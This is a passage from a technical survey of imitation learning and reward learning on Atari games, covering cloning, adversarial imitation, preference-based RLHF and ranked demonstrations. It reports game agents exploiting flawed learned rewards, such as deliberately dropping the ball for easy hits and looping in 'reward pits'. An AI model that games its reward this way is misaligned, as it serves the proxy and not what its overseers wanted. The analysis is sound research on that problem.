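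These figures slightly overstate how well cloning works, because the best choice of data and delay differed from game to game and could be found only by checking the game score. The quality of the play mattered more than the amount. In *Space Invaders*, training on the two best episodes (about 20,000 frames) produced a score of 193, and training on the full set of four million frames produced 190.

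Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) addressed the timing fault in *Atari-HEAD* by using an emulator that stopped at every frame until the player chose an action, or ran at 20 frames a second if the player held a key down. Four amateurs played 20 games for 117 hours, making nearly 8 million recorded actions, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. With time to think, they averaged 440 points in *Breakout* and 38,715 in *Montezuma's Revenge* in 15-minute sessions, compared with about 30 and 4,750 for the professional tester whose scores are the usual human reference.

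The clones scored far lower than the players they copied. Kanervisto and colleagues list the scores that Zhang's group obtained by cloning as 970 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, 1,168 in *Ms. Pac-Man* and 247 in *Space Invaders*, which are between 2% and 7% of the players' averages. Zhang and colleagues report that a network that also learned to predict where the players were looking improved on cloning alone by an average of 115%.

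*Learning Representations in Video Game Agents with Supervised Contrastive Imitation Learning* (Celemin, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) added a training term to plain cloning on these recordings. The term trains the network to represent two screens more similarly if the player took the same action on both, and less similarly otherwise. Measured from the level of random play, scores rose by 3% in *Space Invaders*, 27% in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 33% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The experiments started from Kanervisto's code, whose *Ms. Pac-Man* clones reached about 5% of the human reference, so a 33% gain would still leave them below 7%.

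It is hard to tell from the loss alone whether a clone is improving. Kanervisto and colleagues found that the loss fell throughout training, but the game score stopped rising after the first 10% to 50% of it. In a 2023 scaling study, Tuyls and colleagues found a closer link between loss and score when they compared networks of different sizes, trained on large amounts of play by trained agents. In a range of Atari games, both improved smoothly with more computation. The findings are compatible because a larger network can improve both even if training a small one for longer improves only the loss. But the demonstrators in the scaling study were themselves networks, and human play may be harder to predict.

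### When more information makes a clone worse

A clone can also predict actions from the wrong cues. Kanervisto and colleagues give an example from the shooting game *Doom*, in which firing a plasma gun leaves a blue flash on the weapon. Many recorded frames with the fire button pressed show the flash, so a network can learn to fire when it sees blue. Because the flash is an effect of firing, a clone that relies on it will have no cue to fire the first shot.

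Such errors are examples of causal confusion, the subject of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). In their Atari test, they printed the player's previous action on each screen. Clones trained on these screens played worse than clones trained on the original ones, even though the change only added information.

If a player repeats the previous action on 90 of every 100 decisions, which is plausible at 15 decisions a second, a network that copies the printed previous action is right 90% of the time without using any information about the game. It gets the other 10 decisions wrong, and these are the changes of direction and well-timed shots that make up most of the skill. During play, the printed action is the clone's own, so a clone that starts by standing still will tend to keep standing still.

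*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) repeats the test on 20 Atari games with the players' previous actions written over the frames. Clones lost 47.8% of their performance on average, compared with 34.0% for clones trained with an extra term that directed the network towards where players had looked. Gaze helps here because people look at ghosts and missiles and have no reason to look at the printed actions.

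Ordinary Atari input leaks the same information less obviously, because the usual stack of four frames shows how the player's character has just moved, which often reveals the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Kanervisto and colleagues avoided it by showing their network one frame at a time, but the network then lost the motion information that a stack provides.

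De Haan and colleagues' own remedy has three steps. First, a network separates the screen into factors. Next, a policy learns to act on any subset of those factors. Finally, a limited number of trial games or questions to the expert determines which subset is right. More recordings of the same kind could not identify the right subset, because the cue and the action occur together in all of them. The number of subsets doubles with each added factor, and *Fighting Copycat Agents* points out that the method had worked only in simplified environments where the misleading cue was added deliberately.

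### Adversarial imitation

Cloning judges each action separately. Adversarial imitation lets the agent play, and rewards it for play that resembles the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. A second network, the discriminator, sees a screen and an action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that they came from the demonstrator. Training adjusts it to maximise

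average of log D over the demonstrator's play + average of log(1 − D) over the agent's play.

The agent uses reinforcement learning to maximize a reward that increases with D, and training alternates between the two networks. Unlike a clone, the agent collects reward over a whole game, so it has an incentive to return to familiar screens after a mistake.

Suppose that on a certain screen the demonstrator goes left 80% of the time and the agent 20%, and that both see the screen equally often. The optimal discriminator D outputs 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. A common choice of reward, −log(1 − D), gives 1.61 for left and 0.22 for right, so the agent shifts to the left. Both rewards are positive, so this version also rewards the agent just for surviving. Once the agent also goes left 80% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for either action. The agent has learned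 to imitate, but a new agent could not learn the choice from this final reward.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) was designed to leave a usable reward behind. It forces the discriminator into the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the agent's current probability of taking the action and f is the learned reward. In the example, f settles at log 0.8 = −0.22 for left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for right. It stays there when the agent catches up, because the change in D comes from π. In theory, then, f ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. In practice the finished reward can still be useless, as Gleave and colleagues found when new agents trained on AIRL rewards failed in their maze.

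Tucker and colleagues adapted AIRL to screen images and tried it on *Enduro*, a racing game. They gave the learner eight games played by an agent that was trained on the true reward and scored more than 400 points. With only the changes needed to accept images, the method scored zero, the same as random play.

They then made three changes. They trained the discriminator on several earlier batches of play as well as the agent's latest 1,024 steps, which were all the original method used. They rescaled the learned reward after each update to keep its average and spread constant. In some runs, they also replaced the reward network's pixel input with a compressed description of the screen, produced by a second network designed to preserve small objects such as balls.

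The larger batches raised the agent's score above zero, with or without the compressed description. The agent learned to accelerate and stay on the road but still ran into other cars and scored far below the demonstrator. In *Catcher*, a much simpler non-Atari game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert.

Tucker and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was memorising the eight demonstrations. It could then reject everything the agent did, good or bad, which would give the agent no signal about which attempts were better. They tested this by showing the discriminator new demonstrations by the same expert. Ideally, it should misclassify these as the agent's play half the time, and a higher rate means it has memorised the original demonstrations rather than learned the expert's style. Larger batches cut the rate sharply in both games.

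Memorising can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Enduro*, the compressed description with the smallest batch produced a lower error rate than raw pixels with the largest, yet batch size affected the agents' play more than the type of input did. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that larger batches may help in some other way. Their rescaling also adds a constant at every step, which, contrary to their assumption, can change the best policy in a game that can end early.

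Tucker and colleagues did not freeze the learned reward f and train a new agent on it, so the few points their agent scored in *Enduro* do not show whether f is a good reward.

### Imitation with simpler rewards

Much of the later work still lets the agent play but avoids training two networks against each other. SQIL, which Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed in 2019, replaces the discriminator with constant rewards of 1 for every step in the demonstrations and 0 for every step of the agent's own play. An ordinary Q-learning algorithm then trains on a mixture of both. An action that leads back to a demonstrated screen gains value through the Bellman equation, so the agent learns to recover from mistakes. Reddy and colleagues reported that SQIL beat cloning and was competitive with GAIL on tasks that included Atari games.

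DRIL, which Brantley, Sun and Henaff published in 2020, trains several clones on the same recordings from different starting points. The clones tend to choose the same action on familiar screens and different actions on unfamiliar ones. DRIL penalises the agent wherever the clones disagree, so the agent learns to stay where the recordings are informative, while it also keeps training on the demonstrator's actions. The penalty is fixed before the agent starts to play, which makes it easier to optimise than a discriminator that keeps changing. Brantley, Sun and Henaff reported that DRIL matched or clearly beat both cloning and GAIL across several Atari games.

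One reward encourages the agent to do what was recorded, and the other encourages it to stay in situations where the recordings can guide it. Neither contains any information about the game, so both would work equally well with a demonstrator who was trying to lose. When such an agent scores well, it is because the demonstrator played well and the agent copied that play faithfully.

IQ-Learn, from 2021, comes closer to inferring a goal. It learns one function, Q(s, a), from the demonstrations and from play, and reads both the policy and the reward off it. The policy obeys the exponential rule for a fallible demonstrator, and the reward follows from rearranging a version of the Bellman equation:

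r = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of V(s′), where V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a)).

IQ-Learn trains a single function, so it avoids the instability that can arise when two networks are trained against each other. Its results depend heavily on how much demonstration data it has. Wizwand, a site that collates benchmark results, lists a score of 320 in *Breakout* with 20 demonstrations from an expert that scored 376, though this is a second-hand figure for a single game. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested IQ-Learn on six Atari games with only a small fraction of one playthrough to learn from, and it fell short of the expert in all six. It scored 225 in *Q\*bert*, where the expert averaged 6,246, and zero in *Beam Rider*.

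### Learning from video alone

All of these methods need the demonstrator's actions, but most recordings of people playing games don't show the joystick. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys ways around this problem. An agent can experiment until it can guess which action leads from one screen to the next, then fill in the demonstrator's missing actions and clone them. Alternatively, it can earn reward for reaching the same screens as the demonstrator and find the actions by trial and error.

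Aytar and colleagues took the second route in 2018, using YouTube videos of *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall* and *Private Eye*. The videos differed from the emulator's output in size, colour and framing, so comparing pixels would not have worked. Instead, the researchers trained a network to estimate the time between two video frames, and between a frame and a snippet of the soundtrack. This task requires the network to encode what changes as the game progresses, such as the room and the items collected, but lets it ignore colour balance. The researchers then marked checkpoints along one video and rewarded the agent each time the network's representation of its screen came close to that of the next checkpoint.

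Tucker and colleagues wrote that the agents outperformed the average human in all three games, and Aytar's group reported that they could do so without any reward from the game. These are among the hardest Atari games for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the result stands out against the cloning scores. The checkpoints explain much of this success because they break a long route into short steps, each with its own reward. This suits games in which progress means getting from one place to the next. The results are weaker evidence for how the method would do in games like *Breakout*, where good play means responding to the ball and no two games follow the same path.

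### What it means to beat the expert

The 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues reports scores well above the demonstrator's from very little data. Their expert was an agent trained on the true reward for 10 million steps. They recorded its play until it lost its first life and gave the learner only the first tenth of the usual amount, that is, 10% of a one-life recording. Their method, ILDE, adds three rewards together:

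- an imitation reward from a discriminator of the GAIL type, with a limit on how much information it may take from each screen (a variant known as VAIL);
- a curiosity reward, equal to the error of a network that has trained on the demonstration to predict the next screen;
- a bonus for screens that are unlike the others in the agent's recent play.

The table gives average scores over ten runs. For comparison, the last column shows the range of scores in Hester and colleagues' human recordings of the same games, where each episode was limited to 20 minutes.

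| Game | Trained expert | VAIL alone | ILDE without imitation reward | ILDE | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 91 | 11,453 | 11,453 | 12,594–19,844 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 979 | 60,931 | 64,498 | 1,800–6,190 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 5,081 | 43,708 | 59,109 | 35,000–60,000 |
| Q\*bert | 6,246 | 3,754 | 54,169 | 70,566 | 80,700–99,450 |
| Krull | 6,520 | 7,937 | 27,495 | 23,716 | 8,040–13,730 |
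| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 219 | 16,526 | 25,361 | none |

ILDE averages 5.33 times the expert's score and beats the expert in every game, although the margin in *Star Gunner* is well within the variation between runs. Imitation contributes little to this result. The discriminator alone averages 0.37 times the expert's score, and ILDE without it still averages 4.71. By contrast, removing the curiosity reward lowers the average to 0.64.

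The prediction network is most accurate on play like the expert's, so the curiosity reward is highest when the agent does something the expert did not do. Zhao and colleagues replaced the expert's actions with random ones half the time in *Beam Rider*, and the learner still scored 10,735. They present this as robustness to noise, but it also suggests that the learner took very little from the expert's choices.

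The method assumes that the task rewards the search for novelty, and the paper attributes part of the method's success to these games meeting that assumption. An agent that survives and clears levels sees new screens and also scores points. The gains were smaller on simulated robot tasks, where novelty and reward are less closely aligned. A score five times the expert's is therefore poor evidence that the method inferred the expert's goal.

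Beating the expert also means more when the expert is good. In *Beam Rider* and *Q\*bert*, ILDE achieved at least six times the expert's score but still scored below the worst human recording. In *Demon Attack*, the expert outscored every human recording. ILDE also had 50 million steps of play, five times as many as the expert, so some of its advantage may come from practice.

Trained experts are also easier to imitate than people. Hester and colleagues note that in earlier work with a trained network as demonstrator, the learner had the same input and architecture as the demonstrator, so it could certainly represent the policy it was copying. It may not be able to represent the policy of a person who plays from memory or reacts a quarter of a second late. A trained expert has also been trained only to maximize the game score, so its recordings, like a synthetic labeller's answers, contain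 no human preference that differs from the score.

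## Experiments that learn a reward from comparisons during training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used preference comparisons instead of demonstrations. The reward network learned from people's answers while the agent trained on the reward network's output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the 2017 paper as the primary reference for RLHF methods.

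### The training loop

The method trains a policy and a reward function, both of them neural networks, by repeating five steps:

1. The policy plays the game.
2. The software cuts clips from this play and selects pairs of them.
3. A person picks the better clip in each pair, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
4. The reward network trains on the answers, leaving out the "can't tell" ones.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the learned reward, and the policy plays on.

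The steps run side by side, so the policy does not stop to wait for answers. An Atari clip lasts 25 decisions, or about 1.7 seconds. The first 500 pairs show an untrained policy, and the reward network trains on them before the policy learns anything, because an agent that follows an untrained reward may pick up bad habits that it never loses. After that, the software asks for comparisons at a rate proportional to

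5 million / (T + 5 million),

where T is the number of frames played. The rate halves by 5 million frames and falls to a tenth by 45 million. The reward network trains on only the latest 3,000 answers, which keeps it up to date with the kind of play the agent now produces.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons made later in training matter by collecting all of them at the start. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner at *Pong* loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips are mostly evidence about losing, with very little about winning. Agents that train on a frozen reward can have similar problems.

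### From answers to rewards

The reward network takes the usual stack of four pictures and outputs a number. Adding up its outputs over each clip gives two sums, R₁ and R₂, which replace the true returns in the usual model of a fallible labeller. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. If the sums are 2 and 1, P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73.

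According to this formula, people almost never make a mistake when one clip is much better than the other. In reality they sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P),

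where μ is 1 if the person preferred clip 1, 0 if they preferred clip 2 and 0.5 if they called a tie. With P at 0.71, the loss is 0.35 if the person chose clip 1, 1.23 if they chose clip 2 and 0.79 for a tie. A tie pushes the two sums together, since its loss is lowest (0.69) when they are equal.

The 10% correction makes little difference in this example, but a large one when the sums are far apart. If the sums are 10 and 0 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is 10 without the correction and 3 with it, so a single mistake has much less effect on the reward network.

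Because all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to the learned reward at every step does not change how they compare. The constant is harmless here because Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent. Each new game starts as soon as the last one finishes, so the agent experiences one long episode in which every policy collects the same constant at every step. They hid the ends for a different reason, to avoid giving the agent a clue about the task that did not come from a person. Instead, the synthetic labeller applies a penalty when a game ends, except in *Pong*, and the agent has to learn about that penalty from the comparisons.

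The original method trains three reward networks on different samples of the answers and averages their outputs. It asks people about the pairs on which the three networks disagree most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way made the results worse. Ibarz and colleagues later returned to one network and random pairs after finding that choosing pairs by disagreement did not improve results and slowed down the reward updates.

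### Seven games with human and synthetic labels

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on the seven games that Mnih and colleagues had used in 2013. The human labellers were contractors, who first played each game for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. A short guide listed good and bad events for each game. In *Pong*, for example, knocking the ball past the opponent was good and letting it past one's own paddle was bad.

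People took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison. The 5,500 comparisons for one game took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The clips covered at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million decisions, or 0.55%.

Agents trained with synthetic labels scored close to agents trained on the true reward in *Beam Rider* and *Pong*, even with only 3,300 comparisons. They approached that level more slowly in *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*. They never reached it in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, although they often cleared the first level of *Space Invaders* and scored 20 in *Breakout*, or 50 with enough labels.

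In most games, agents trained on human labels did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and 5,500 human labels often gave results similar to those from about 3,300 synthetic ones. In *Q\*bert*, however, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Enduro*, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the game's points at first. The labellers favoured clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking, which gave it something to learn from. Each human result comes from a single run and each synthetic one from an average of three, so small differences between them mean little.

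Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with DQN instead of A2C, the original algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly. The table compares scores from training with only synthetic labels and no demonstrations.

| Game | A2C, 3,300 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
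| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Scores depended heavily on the reinforcement learning algorithm, and neither A2C nor DQN was better in every game. A2C scored zero in *Enduro*, where DQN scored 1,600, but it did at least twice as well as DQN in *Beam Rider*. A2C's failure in *Enduro* doesn't necessarily mean the learned reward was at fault, because a different algorithm could do well with the same kind of labels. In *Seaquest*, the agents came near the level of training on the true reward with about 1,200 points, but that baseline was weak, since the worst of Hester and colleagues' human recordings scored 56,510.

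### Nine games with demonstrations added

Comparisons help little when none of the clips shows behaviour worth preferring. An untrained agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* earns no points, so a synthetic labeller labels nearly every pair a tie. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by starting from recordings of human play from Hester and colleagues.

In this version, the policy first learns to copy the recordings and then plays, so the first clips already show some competent behaviour. The annotator compares 500 pairs of clips, and the reward network trains on the answers. The policy then trains on the recordings again, now with learned rewards attached, before starting 500 rounds of 100,000 decisions each. A synthetic annotator provides new comparisons after every round. Human contractors provide them about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so the agent could make more than a million decisions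 before anyone corrects the reward.

The full schedule uses 6,800 comparisons, and the reduced ones use 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Ibarz and colleagues calculate labelling time at 750 comparisons an hour, so the full schedule takes about nine hours. At 300 an hour, it would take about 23 hours.

In one variant, the software also generates labels without taking any human time. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips in the first batch with a random clip from the recordings and marks the recorded one as better. Some of these labels will be wrong because the agent sometimes plays better than the person did.

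The next table gives this variant's scores with the full schedule and synthetic labels, averaged over three runs after 50 million decisions. The last column gives scores for the same reinforcement learning method trained on the true reward with the same kind of demonstrations.

| Game | Average of the recordings | Trained on learned reward | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
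| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained on the learned reward scored higher than the one trained on the true reward in *Pong* and *Private Eye*, and reached between 62% and 79% of its score in *Beam Rider*, *Enduro*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q\*bert*. It did much worse in *Hero* and *Breakout*, and reached only 4% in *Seaquest*. The agent trained on the true reward had far more information, because it received a reward at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues argue that an agent given the true reward on only 1% of its steps would perform very poorly.

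Most of the 52,000 points in *Private Eye* may come from copying, since Hester and colleagues' clone had already scored about 43,000 after training on recordings of the same player, without any reward. Without the automatic labels, comparisons made the agent play much worse in this game.

Demonstrations helped most in games where points are hard to find. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In *Q\*bert*, demonstrations plus 1,133 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. But demonstrations hurt performance in *Enduro*, because the agent soon drove better than the demonstrator while the objective still trained it to imitate the demonstrator's actions. Gradually removing the imitation term from the objective raised the score in *Enduro* but lowered it in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*.

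Breakout has a similar problem. The best strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it, but none of the recordings shows this. Automatic labels that prefer the recorded clips therefore made the agent worse. Scores also varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered the tunnel strategy.

### Why the *Seaquest* agents did not surface

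In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers and has to surface before the air runs out. None of Ibarz and colleagues' agents learned to surface, which limited their scores in every version of the experiment. The demonstrations did not solve the problem, even though the demonstrator scored more than 56,000 and must have surfaced many times to do so.

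The main cause was the decision to hide the ends of games. An ordinary agent that runs out of air eventually reaches the end of the game and can score no more points. These agents went straight into a new game, with only a small penalty from the synthetic labeller. Suppose that shooting earns one unit of learned reward a second, a trip to the surface takes up ten seconds of shooting time, and the end of a game subtracts five units. Surfacing then gives up ten units and suffocating loses at most five, so an agent that maximises the learned reward should stay down and keep shooting.

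The player also earns a large bonus for bringing a full load of divers to the surface, but a labeller that always picks the higher-scoring clip does not reveal how large the bonus is. To learn that one event is worth far more than another, the reward network needs other comparisons that link them through events of intermediate value, and a few thousand labels may not include enough of these. A 1.7-second clip is also unlikely to show the player both collecting the divers and delivering them.

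A score of 500 in *Seaquest* is weak evidence about what people or programs can teach through comparisons, because it partly reflects a change the experimenters made to keep the end of the game from revealing information about the task.

### When people and the score disagree

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their method with human contractors, using demonstrations but no automatic labels. Human labels led to a higher score than synthetic ones only in *Beam Rider*. They led to similar scores in most of the other games and clearly lower scores in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*.

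When an agent trained on synthetic labels scores poorly, the reward network may not fit the labels, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. Human labels add two more possible causes, because people make mistakes and may want something other than a high score.

The contractors' error rate was between 5% and 10%. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding them to the synthetic labels. Errors at that rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, possibly because the agent rarely scores there. Suppose that only 2% of 6,800 comparisons include a clip in which the agent earns points. That makes 136 comparisons informative and 6,664 ties. If the labeller mistakenly prefers one clip in 5% of the ties, there will be 333 false preferences, more than twice the number of informative answers. In a game where the agent scores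 constantly, errors would be a small minority of the labels.

Random mistakes therefore probably don't explain the low scores in *Pong* and *Breakout*. In these games, people favoured clips in which the paddle hit the ball over clips in which the agent scored. This is understandable, because most 1.7-second clips don't contain a point. If neither clip contains one, a synthetic labeller calls a tie, but a person can still see which agent hit the ball. The guide that Christiano and colleagues wrote for *Breakout* also lists hitting the ball ahead of breaking the blocks.

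The agents learned to let the ball drop sometimes, because the restart offered an easy hit. For example, if the learned reward is 1 for a hit and −0.3 for a lost ball, losing the ball and hitting the next one earns 0.7. In *Breakout* itself, the player loses a life in the same sequence.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, contractors marked clips down when the character died. The game doesn't deduct points for deaths, and a good player may lose several lives while exploring. The learned reward made the agent passive. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, apparently to encourage exploration. These labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

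How to interpret a low score in these cases depends on what the labeller wanted. If the labeller cared more about survival than treasure, an agent that stands still and stays alive has learned correctly, and the game score is the wrong measure. But the contractors' job was to teach an agent to play the game, so they probably wanted progress without deaths. A 1.7-second clip can show a death but not progress through a series of rooms, so the labels contained much more information about deaths. The reward network may therefore have learned the labels correctly without learning what the contractors wanted.

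The game score can't distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would be to show the labellers the finished agents and ask whether they approve. The score is also an unreliable way to count labelling errors, because a labeller who prefers a hit to a point disagrees with the score but hasn't made a mistake.

People's extra judgements sometimes help the agent. The contractors in the 2017 experiment departed from the score in *Enduro* too, when they rewarded progress towards overtaking, and the agent's score rose. Ibarz and colleagues suggest the same explanation for *Beam Rider*. Rewarding a step towards the goal helps the agent if the step usually leads there, but not if the agent can collect the reward by repeating the step.

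### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

Most experiments still use synthetic labellers, which don't tire or make accidental errors and judge behaviour only by points. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls evaluation on such perfect answers unrealistic. It introduces a benchmark with one perfect simulated teacher and five others, each with one human weakness or habit.

| Teacher | How it answers |
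|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses the better clip with the Bradley-Terry probability |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two clips earn nearly the same reward |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to what happens late in the clip |

The Stochastic teacher prefers the first of two clips with probability exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)), where β measures how reliable the teacher is. The benchmark sets β to 1, which gives the ordinary formula. With β = 5, the teacher would choose a clip that earns 2 over one that earns 1 more than 99% of the time, and with β = 0 it would choose at random. The Myopic teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step that remains in the clip. In a clip of 25 steps, a point earned on the first step would count for 0.08 of a point earned on the last.

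Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, an updated version of the 2017 method and PEBBLE, which lets the agent explore widely before it gets feedback. They scored each algorithm by dividing its agent's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Both did fairly well with the perfect, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic ones. On a task with a four-legged walking robot, the Skip and Equal teachers produced better results than the perfect teacher.

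Skalse and colleagues found that errors like the Stochastic teacher's can be informative, assuming unlimited data. With a limited number of answers, the errors are mostly noise, so the poor results with this teacher are consistent with that finding.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to Atari, because Lee and colleagues' benchmark uses simulated robots and gives the agents exact numerical descriptions of the scene. They deliberately left out images and rare rewards, which bring problems of their own. A 10% error rate often hurt their agents, whereas Ibarz and colleagues found similar rates did little damage in most Atari games.

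The simulated teachers also leave out the problem that did the most harm in *Pong* and *Breakout*, a mismatch between the teacher's aims and the score. Each computes its answers from the true reward and then distorts them, and none is designed to favor a hit over a point or penalize a death that the game ignores. An algorithm could therefore cope with every teacher in the benchmark and still do badly with a person whose aims differ from the score.

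### Results from 2025 and 2026

Synthetic labels remain common. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses simulated feedback because it allows larger experiments that others can reproduce. *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, a tutorial for the open-source library imitation, trains an agent on *Asteroids* with a synthetic labeller and episodes of constant length. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows the 2017 procedure, including the three reward networks, on simulated robots. It draws 100,000 comparisons for each task, which would take a person 133 hours to label at 750 an hour.

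Some recent experiments involve people. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected feedback from 50 evaluators on three tasks with visual input and converted it into preferences. For the 15 evaluators who scored best on cognitive tests, learning from each person separately beat the earlier method. Combining preferences by vote worked best for both the top 15 and all 50, and in the more complex tasks it beat expert-designed rewards. Voting could reduce the random errors that harmed learning in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it would not help if most labellers shared the preference for hitting the ball.

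In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report results with human labels on five Atari games. Fifteen people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs of clips per game, for a total of 750 judgements. The method is offline, so the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded play instead of playing during training. The method chooses the pairs whose answers should reveal most about which policy is best. It also lowers the discount factor where its estimates of future reward disagree, so the agent relies less on distant rewards that may be wrong.

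OPRIDE scored 13,535 in *Q\*bert*, compared with 8,294 for the best of the four other offline methods tested. The table shows the results for the other four games. For context, it also includes scores from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for two agents trained on the true reward for 10 million frames.

| Game | Best other offline method | OPRIDE | DQN, true reward | DreamerV3, true reward |
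|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 357 | 427 | 2,381 | 7,319 |
| Breakout | 154 | 257 | 21 | 137 |
| Pong | 15.3 | 17.8 | −4 | 16 |
| Seaquest | 2,941 | 3,478 | 299 | 3,416 |

These scores are much higher than those from 2017 and 2018 in *Breakout* and *Seaquest*, and they come from far fewer comparisons. However, an offline agent also benefits from any good play in the recordings, so the scores do not show that an agent now learns more from 750 judgements than one once did from 6,800. If the recorded submarine surfaces for air, for example, the agent can learn to do the same without any help from the reward. Training the same method on the same recordings with meaningless rewards would show how much the human judgements contribute. In *Asterix*, OPRIDE beat the other offline methods but scored less than a fifth of what DQN, a design from 2013, scored with the true reward.

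## Experiments that learn a reward from ranked demonstrations

To learn a reward from ranked demonstrations, someone orders a few recordings from worst to best, a network learns a reward from that order, and an agent trains on the reward with no further human feedback. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They wanted an agent that plays better than any of the demonstrations it learns from.

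### How T-REX learns from 12 recordings

Brown and colleagues recorded 12 games by an agent at successive stages of its training on the true reward, early enough for the play to be poor. They ranked the games by score, which settles the order of 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. This is very little data for a neural network, so the software cuts the recordings into thousands of clips:

1. It picks two recordings at random.
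2. It cuts a clip of 50 to 100 observations (roughly three to seven seconds) from the worse one.
3. It cuts an equally long clip from the better one, starting at the same point in the game or later.
4. It labels the clip from the better recording as the preferred one.

The reward network trains on 6,000 such pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula from the 2017 preference method. Some labels are wrong because a good game contains bad moments. The rule about starting points prevents comparisons between the end of a bad game and the opening of a good one, and it encourages a reward that rises as the game advances. The network needs only the screens, so the recordings can leave out the player's actions.

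An agent then trains on the frozen reward for 50 million frames with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A sigmoid function first maps each reward to a number between 0 and 1, so every step earns a positive reward and an agent can raise its return just by staying alive. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot correct for this bonus.

### Why a ranking can point beyond the best recording

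Most inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward that makes the demonstrator nearly optimal. Suppose a player breaks 5, 10 and 15 bricks in three games of *Breakout*, ranked from worst to best. A reward that makes the 15-brick game optimal has to give nothing for a sixteenth brick. A reward of 1 per brick fits the ranking and still rewards bricks after the fifteenth, so an agent that maximises it will try to clear the wall. But if the three games lasted 30, 50 and 70 seconds, a reward of 1 per second fits the ranking equally well.

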